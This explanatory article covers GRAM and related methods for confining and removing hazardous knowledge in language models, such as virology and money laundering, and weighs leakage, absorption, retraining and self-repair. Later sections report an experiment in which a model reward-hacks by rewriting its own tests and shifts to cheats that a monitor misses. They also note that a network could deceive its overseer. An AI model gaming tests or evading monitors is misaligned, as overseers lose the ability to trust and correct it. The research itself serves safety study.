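During training, the core includes everything outside the auxiliary modules, such as the attention layers. After training, the developer chooses which subjects a particular copy should know and switches off or deletes the modules for other subjects. The bank could restrict an agent's knowledge this way, as it already restricts an agent's tools.

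If $q$ were 0, the modules would never run on general text during training, so switching one on later would interfere with ordinary work. If $p$ were 1, the core would learn from every specialist text, so removing the modules would remove less knowledge.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the strictest case, in which general weights are frozen whenever the model learns from specialist text. In the main experiments, the general weights still learned from about 30% of specialist batches in the smallest test and 50% in the larger ones.

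### Compute ratio

Raw error is hard to compare between subjects, because some texts are easier to predict than others. Roland and colleagues therefore convert it into a compute ratio. They record how the error of an ordinary network, trained on all the data, falls over the course of its training. If $S(\ell)$ is the number of steps that network needed to reach an error of $\ell$, then

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{S(\ell_{\text{model}})}{S(\ell_{\text{ordinary}})}$$

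where $\ell_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the ordinary network's final error. Suppose the ordinary network trains for 10,000 steps. If the bank's network, with one module off, predicts texts on money laundering as well as the ordinary network did at step 6,000, its ratio on that subject is 0.6. A ratio above 1 means it predicts them better than the finished ordinary network does.

Error falls slowly late in training, so a large difference in compute can correspond to a small difference in error. If error fell in proportion to $s^{-0.1}$, where $s$ is the number of steps, a ratio of 0.6 would mean an error only about 5% higher. A ratio of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the knowledge is left. A network that was never trained on virology papers can still predict much of one from its grammar and general vocabulary, so the ratio for a removed subject stays well above zero. The useful comparison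 is with a network whose developer deleted the specialist texts before training, a method called data filtering.

Raising the probability $p$ makes the core more capable by letting it learn from specialist text, but the core then keeps some of what it learned after the module is removed. On a set of children's stories, raising $p$ from 0 to 1 increased the ratio from 0.90 to 0.97 on general topics and from 0.88 to 1.04 on kept specialist topics, but also from 0.69 to 0.89 on removed topics.

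The other probability, $q$, works best in the middle of its range. When $q$ was 0, the ratio on general topics was 0.98 with all the modules off but 0.87 with one on. When $q$ was 1, the core came to depend on having a module running, and its ratio fell to 0.79 with all of them off.

### Five networks for the price of one

The children's stories covered 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four of these topics, including alien encounters, their own modules in a network with 26 million weights. For comparison, they trained five networks on filtered data, one on the general topics alone and four on the general topics plus one specialist topic each.

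They also tested two other methods. One trains small add-on sets of weights, called adapters, for each specialist topic on top of a network that has learned only the general topics. The other is an unlearning method, which takes a finished network and trains it to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted topics. These are the average compute ratios:

| | General topics | Kept specialist topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after some retraining on them |
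|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's score of 0.94 means it predicted stories on general topics as well as the ordinary network did after 94% of its training. Filtering scored 0.96, a difference within the uncertainty of three runs. Adapters removed more of the knowledge, but their network was noticeably worse at general topics. Unlearning mostly hid the knowledge, since a little retraining restored almost all of it.

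In one story prompt, a boy wakes to a strange whirring sound outside. GRAM continued the story with a small, glowing alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and with tiny silver robots working in the fields when it was off.

Adding modules did little harm. The ratio on general topics stayed at about 0.88 as the number of specialist topics rose from 4 to 20. Since it was no higher with four modules, the extra modules can't explain why it is below 0.94. A likelier reason is that specialist topics took up 20% of the training text in this test, leaving less for general topics. The ratio on removed topics stayed between 0.65 and 0.74, rising gradually as each module received less text to learn from.

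The next test used four real specialist subjects, which were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for a company's private code. A network with 800 million weights was trained on about 16 billion tokens of general text and 40 million on each subject. GRAM's performance was close to that of the filtered networks on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects, and it resisted retraining about as well. GRAM took one-fifth as much training, because filtering needed a separate run for each of the five versions.

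Adapters did about as well as GRAM on this test with the same training compute, but they did worse when several had to work together. With all four GRAM modules on, performance on virology was the same as with the virology module alone, whereas adding the adapters together made performance worse on every subject. This matters for a developer with many kinds of customer, because four modules that combine freely give $2^4 = 16$ versions of a network.

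Finally, Roland and colleagues trained networks of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and kept only virology switched on. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the ratio on removed subjects fell as the networks grew. The researchers suggest that a larger network gets more of its skill in a subject from specialist texts and less from general language, so it loses relatively more skill when the subject is removed.

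That trend is encouraging, but larger networks are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues note in a post about the work. They have only fallen further behind an ordinary network of the same size. The retraining test also used the same amount of text at every size, so larger networks were retrained on less text relative to their original training. The researchers did only one run at each of the two largest sizes. Performance on virology jumped at 5 billion weights, which they attribute to changing how they added up gradients without adjusting how often they sampled the specialist texts to match.

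### When half the labels are missing

A bank that wants to confine knowledge of money laundering has to find the texts that contain it, and it will miss some. Roland and colleagues simulated these missed texts by hiding the labels on half of the training data for a network of 400 million weights. Filtering and adapters had to treat the unlabelled texts as general data, while GRAM ran every module on them and updated all the weights.

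With all its modules removed, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the specialist subjects, against 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. It did slightly worse than filtering on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99. So when labels are missing, GRAM removes more specialist capability than filtering, even though its core could learn from every unlabelled specialist text.

Cloud and colleagues propose absorption as the explanation. In their account, training on labelled texts first builds useful features in the module. When the network later trains on an unlabelled text on the same subject, those features respond to it and improve the prediction. This reduces the error, so the core has less to learn.

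As a toy example, suppose the right output is 1 and the network outputs $c + a$, where $c$ comes from the core and $a$ from the module. If the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - c - a)^2$, training pushes $c$ up with strength $1 - c - a$. That strength is 1 when neither part has learned anything, but only 0.1 when the module already supplies 0.9 and the core still supplies 0.

Evidence for this mechanism is mixed. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) looked for it using a related method called selective gradient masking. They trained a network on English and Spanish stories, with one removable part for Spanish. Text labelled as Spanish updated only that part, and text labelled as English ran with the part switched off. The network trained on all other text in the ordinary way.

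Shilov and colleagues then turned off the masks and measured how strongly new texts would change each part. Spanish text would change the removable part much more than English text would, as expected from absorption. But the two languages would change the rest of the network by similar amounts. The researchers suggest the direction of the changes may matter as well as their size.

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) gives a different account. Its network has shared neurons that run on every document and a pool of "sink" neurons, a few of which run on any given document. Suppose a fact appears in only one document. The shared neurons and that document's sinks both receive a signal to learn it, but training on other documents interferes more with the shared neurons because they run every time. The sinks therefore learn the fact first, and the shared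 neurons then receive little further signal to learn it.

Both mechanisms could operate in GRAM, but Roland and colleagues haven't tested either directly. Their labels were also missing at random, whereas the gaps in a bank's labels would probably follow a pattern, for instance because its classifier recognizes textbooks on financial crime but not novels or court records.

### How much leaks into the core

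Shilov and colleagues also measured how much knowledge from unlabelled texts reaches the weights that remain after removal, which they call leakage. They first trained ordinary networks with different amounts of Spanish, to learn how well a network predicts Spanish after a given amount of exposure. They then removed the Spanish part from their own network and found the ordinary network that did equally well. If that network had received $T_{\text{equivalent}}$ Spanish tokens, then

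$$\text{leakage} = \frac{T_{\text{equivalent}}}{T_{\text{unlabelled}}}$$

In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. After the Spanish module was removed, the network did as well on Spanish as an ordinary network trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage, which is the ratio of the second number to the first, was therefore about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the network learns from every text that the filter misses.

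In a network with 64 million weights, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and smaller networks leaked more. If the trend continued, the method would work better on larger networks, where it matters most. But 64 million weights is tiny, and Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English because the two share few words, whereas texts on money laundering use many of the same words as texts on honest accounting.

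In a harder test, researchers tried to remove knowledge of biology from a network of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Selective gradient masking removed more of it than a filter that deleted every article labelled as biology, probably because biology also appears in articles under other labels. It also removed more than a stricter filter that deleted medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well, while keeping more knowledge of those fields. The method needed about 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same level on general text.

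GRAM's boundary is looser than selective gradient masking's in one respect, because its modules exist only in the neuron layers. Selective gradient masking also sets aside an attention head, whereas all of GRAM's attention weights belong to the core. Those weights are trained on every general text and, in the tests on real subjects, on half of the specialist batches too. Nobody has measured GRAM's leakage in Shilov and colleagues' sense, so it isn't known how much specialist knowledge ends up in the shared weights.

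The comparison with filtering doesn't settle this, because a filtered network learns from the same general text. Educational web pages surely contain some information about viruses, and both networks keep whatever they learn there. Switching off a module can therefore work as well as filtering and still leave some knowledge of viruses in the network.

### Subjects that overlap

Some knowledge can't go into a separate module because the network needs it for other work. Cloud and colleagues point out that much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology. Anthropic calls this a deeper open problem, since some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

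Ghosal and colleagues have shown this with individual facts. They trained a network with a billion weights on Wikipedia and gave each of about 6 million articles its own selection of 100 sink neurons from a pool of 8,000. To remove an article, they stopped using its selection. The network could still predict facts that also appeared in other articles, but it lost most facts that appeared only in the removed one. It could still predict some of those, but so could a network trained without the article, which means that the rest of Wikipedia was enough to work them out.

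The bank has the same problem. Its website has to explain who counts as the owner of a company, what documents a customer must provide and why some transfers take longer than others. Someone who understands all this well can infer a fair amount about how people evade the checks. Removing the module takes away the worked-out techniques, but the network can still reason towards them, and a more capable network would get further.

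A user can also put the missing knowledge into the context. On a forum where Roland and colleagues posted their work, a reader asked whether removal would still help once models can learn continually or derive missing knowledge. A reply argued that it would, because a developer who runs the model can watch what users paste in, and because a model that first has to work through millions of tokens of virology is more expensive to misuse. That argument holds for a bank that runs the model on its own website, but it is weaker for models that people can download and run unobserved.

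### Recovery and compensation

Further training can restore removed knowledge, so removal methods can be compared by how much training that takes. In Shilov and colleagues' biology test, a network treated with a standard unlearning method regained its original level after 13 million tokens of biology text. A network trained with selective gradient masking took 92 million, the same as with the strict filter. This suggests that the knowledge was mostly absent from the network trained with masking, whereas unlearning had only hidden it.

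But the absence of a skill gives limited protection too. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) studied models that had never trained on a particular skill. Once the researchers restored the missing training targets, these models reached a set level of the skill with only 2% to 3% of the tokens that a fully trained model had needed. A model with good general abilities learns a missing one quickly. This matters little for the bank, which lets nobody retrain its website's network, but a company that publishes its weights has to assume that someone will try to train the missing skill.

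Networks can also compensate for a missing part without any training. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers switched off one attention layer while a language model was recalling facts, another attention layer increased its effect and made up some of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for single attention heads in a model with a billion weights and found it in many heads of the later layers. The repair was imperfect, so switching off those heads still caused a small but noticeable change in the output.

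Because of this self-repair, the officer can't measure how much a part contributes by ablation alone. If she switches off a part and the decision stays the same, the part may still have contributed to the original decision, with another part compensating for its loss.

Self-repair is less of a threat to the claim that a capability is gone, because GRAM's scores come from running the whole network with the module off and so already include any compensation by the other parts. If those parts could fully replace the virology module, the network would have scored like the ordinary network. But the scores measure how well the network predicts the next token, averaged over ordinary specialist texts, so they don't show whether someone asking persistent questions could still get useful answers.

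### After the first stage of training

Companies turn a network that predicts text into an assistant by training it further. This includes instruction tuning, which teaches the network to follow requests. Roland and colleagues did not test GRAM after instruction tuning or any other later stage. They say further training could reinforce or erode the separation between the core and its modules. For instance, if the bank tuned its network with the money-laundering module on, the core might learn some of the module's content from the training examples.

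Results from a related method suggest that separation can survive. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts in a mixture-of-experts model, then continues with standard fine-tuning. It measures how much of the removal lasts. If $W_B$ is the original model's accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge, $W_0$ the accuracy just after removal and $W_{250\text{M}}$ the accuracy after 250 million tokens of fine-tuning, the share that lasts is

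$$\frac{W_B - W_{250\text{M}}}{W_B - W_0}$$

If accuracy fell from 60% to 30% and then rose to 36%, the share would be 0.8. Fine-tuning reversed most of the removal by the competing methods, but most of this method's removal remained. According to the paper, this is because the competing methods remove a capability by changing the values of weights, and fine-tuning changes the same weights. GRAM also removes whole parts, so there is reason to hope that its removal would last too, but it places its modules differently and trains them from the start.

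Gradient routing can also be applied after the first stage of training, to remove a behaviour instead of knowledge of a subject. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used it against reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on arithmetic puzzles. The model had to return both a solution and the code that tests it, so it could cheat by rewriting the test. A monitor caught the crudest cheat, a test that always passes, but missed subtler ones.

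When training penalized the cheats that the monitor caught, the model learned to use a cheat that the monitor missed, on about 26% of attempts. Ward and colleagues instead left the score unchanged and let the flagged attempts update only a removable part of the model. Before they removed that part, the model cheated on up to 38% of attempts. Afterward it almost never cheated, and it solved about 16 percentage points more of the cheat-proof puzzles than it had before this training. When the researchers removed the same part from a model trained without this restriction on updates, that model still cheated on about 22% of attempts.

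The monitor never affects the score, so the model gains nothing by evading it. OpenAI hoped to avoid such evasion by not grading its models' written reasoning. In this experiment, the model also had little incentive to look for subtler cheats, since the crude one already earned full marks.

The evidence for absorption is weak here. In exploratory tests, Ward and colleagues didn't find the clear difference in gradient sizes that Shilov and colleagues had reported. The method can also fail if the removable part picks up skills the model needs, because removing the part removes those skills too. Or what the part learns from the flagged cheats may not cover the unflagged ones, which then remain in the model. The monitors in these experiments were simple rules with known blind spots, but a bank can't list its own monitor's blind spots in advance.

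### What a switch shows the overseer

A module trained on labelled text has a known meaning, unlike an ordinary cluster or expert, because the officer knows which texts shaped it. She can also measure what the network loses without it. In Roland and colleagues' examples, switching off a module made the network worse at predicting specialist words such as "viral" and "fission" but hardly affected its predictions of the words around them. The officer can also turn a module partly on. Setting its switch $m_i$ between 0 and 1 smoothly raised performance on the module's subject and left performance on general text unaffected.

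From all of this she can learn which capabilities a copy of the network has, but very little about how the network reaches its decision on the furniture importer. Comparing runs with the money-laundering module on and off wouldn't show whether the network had taken the third director into account or had only reacted to a word that often appears in texts about fraud.

Cloud and colleagues suggest monitoring a module while the network runs and treating strong activity as a sign that the network is using the capability. The bank could log that activity for every file. But the module would probably respond to a customer's honest question about fraud as well as to a plan to commit it, much as collusion probes responded to agents that were told to collude but refused. A network can also deceive its overseer using only general knowledge, without activating any specialist module.

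Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and says it isn't sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues expect that building it into a production system would take significant effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid. The developer also has to decide which subjects get modules before training starts. If the bank learns next year that criminals have moved from shell companies to a new scheme, its network will have no module for that scheme to switch off.
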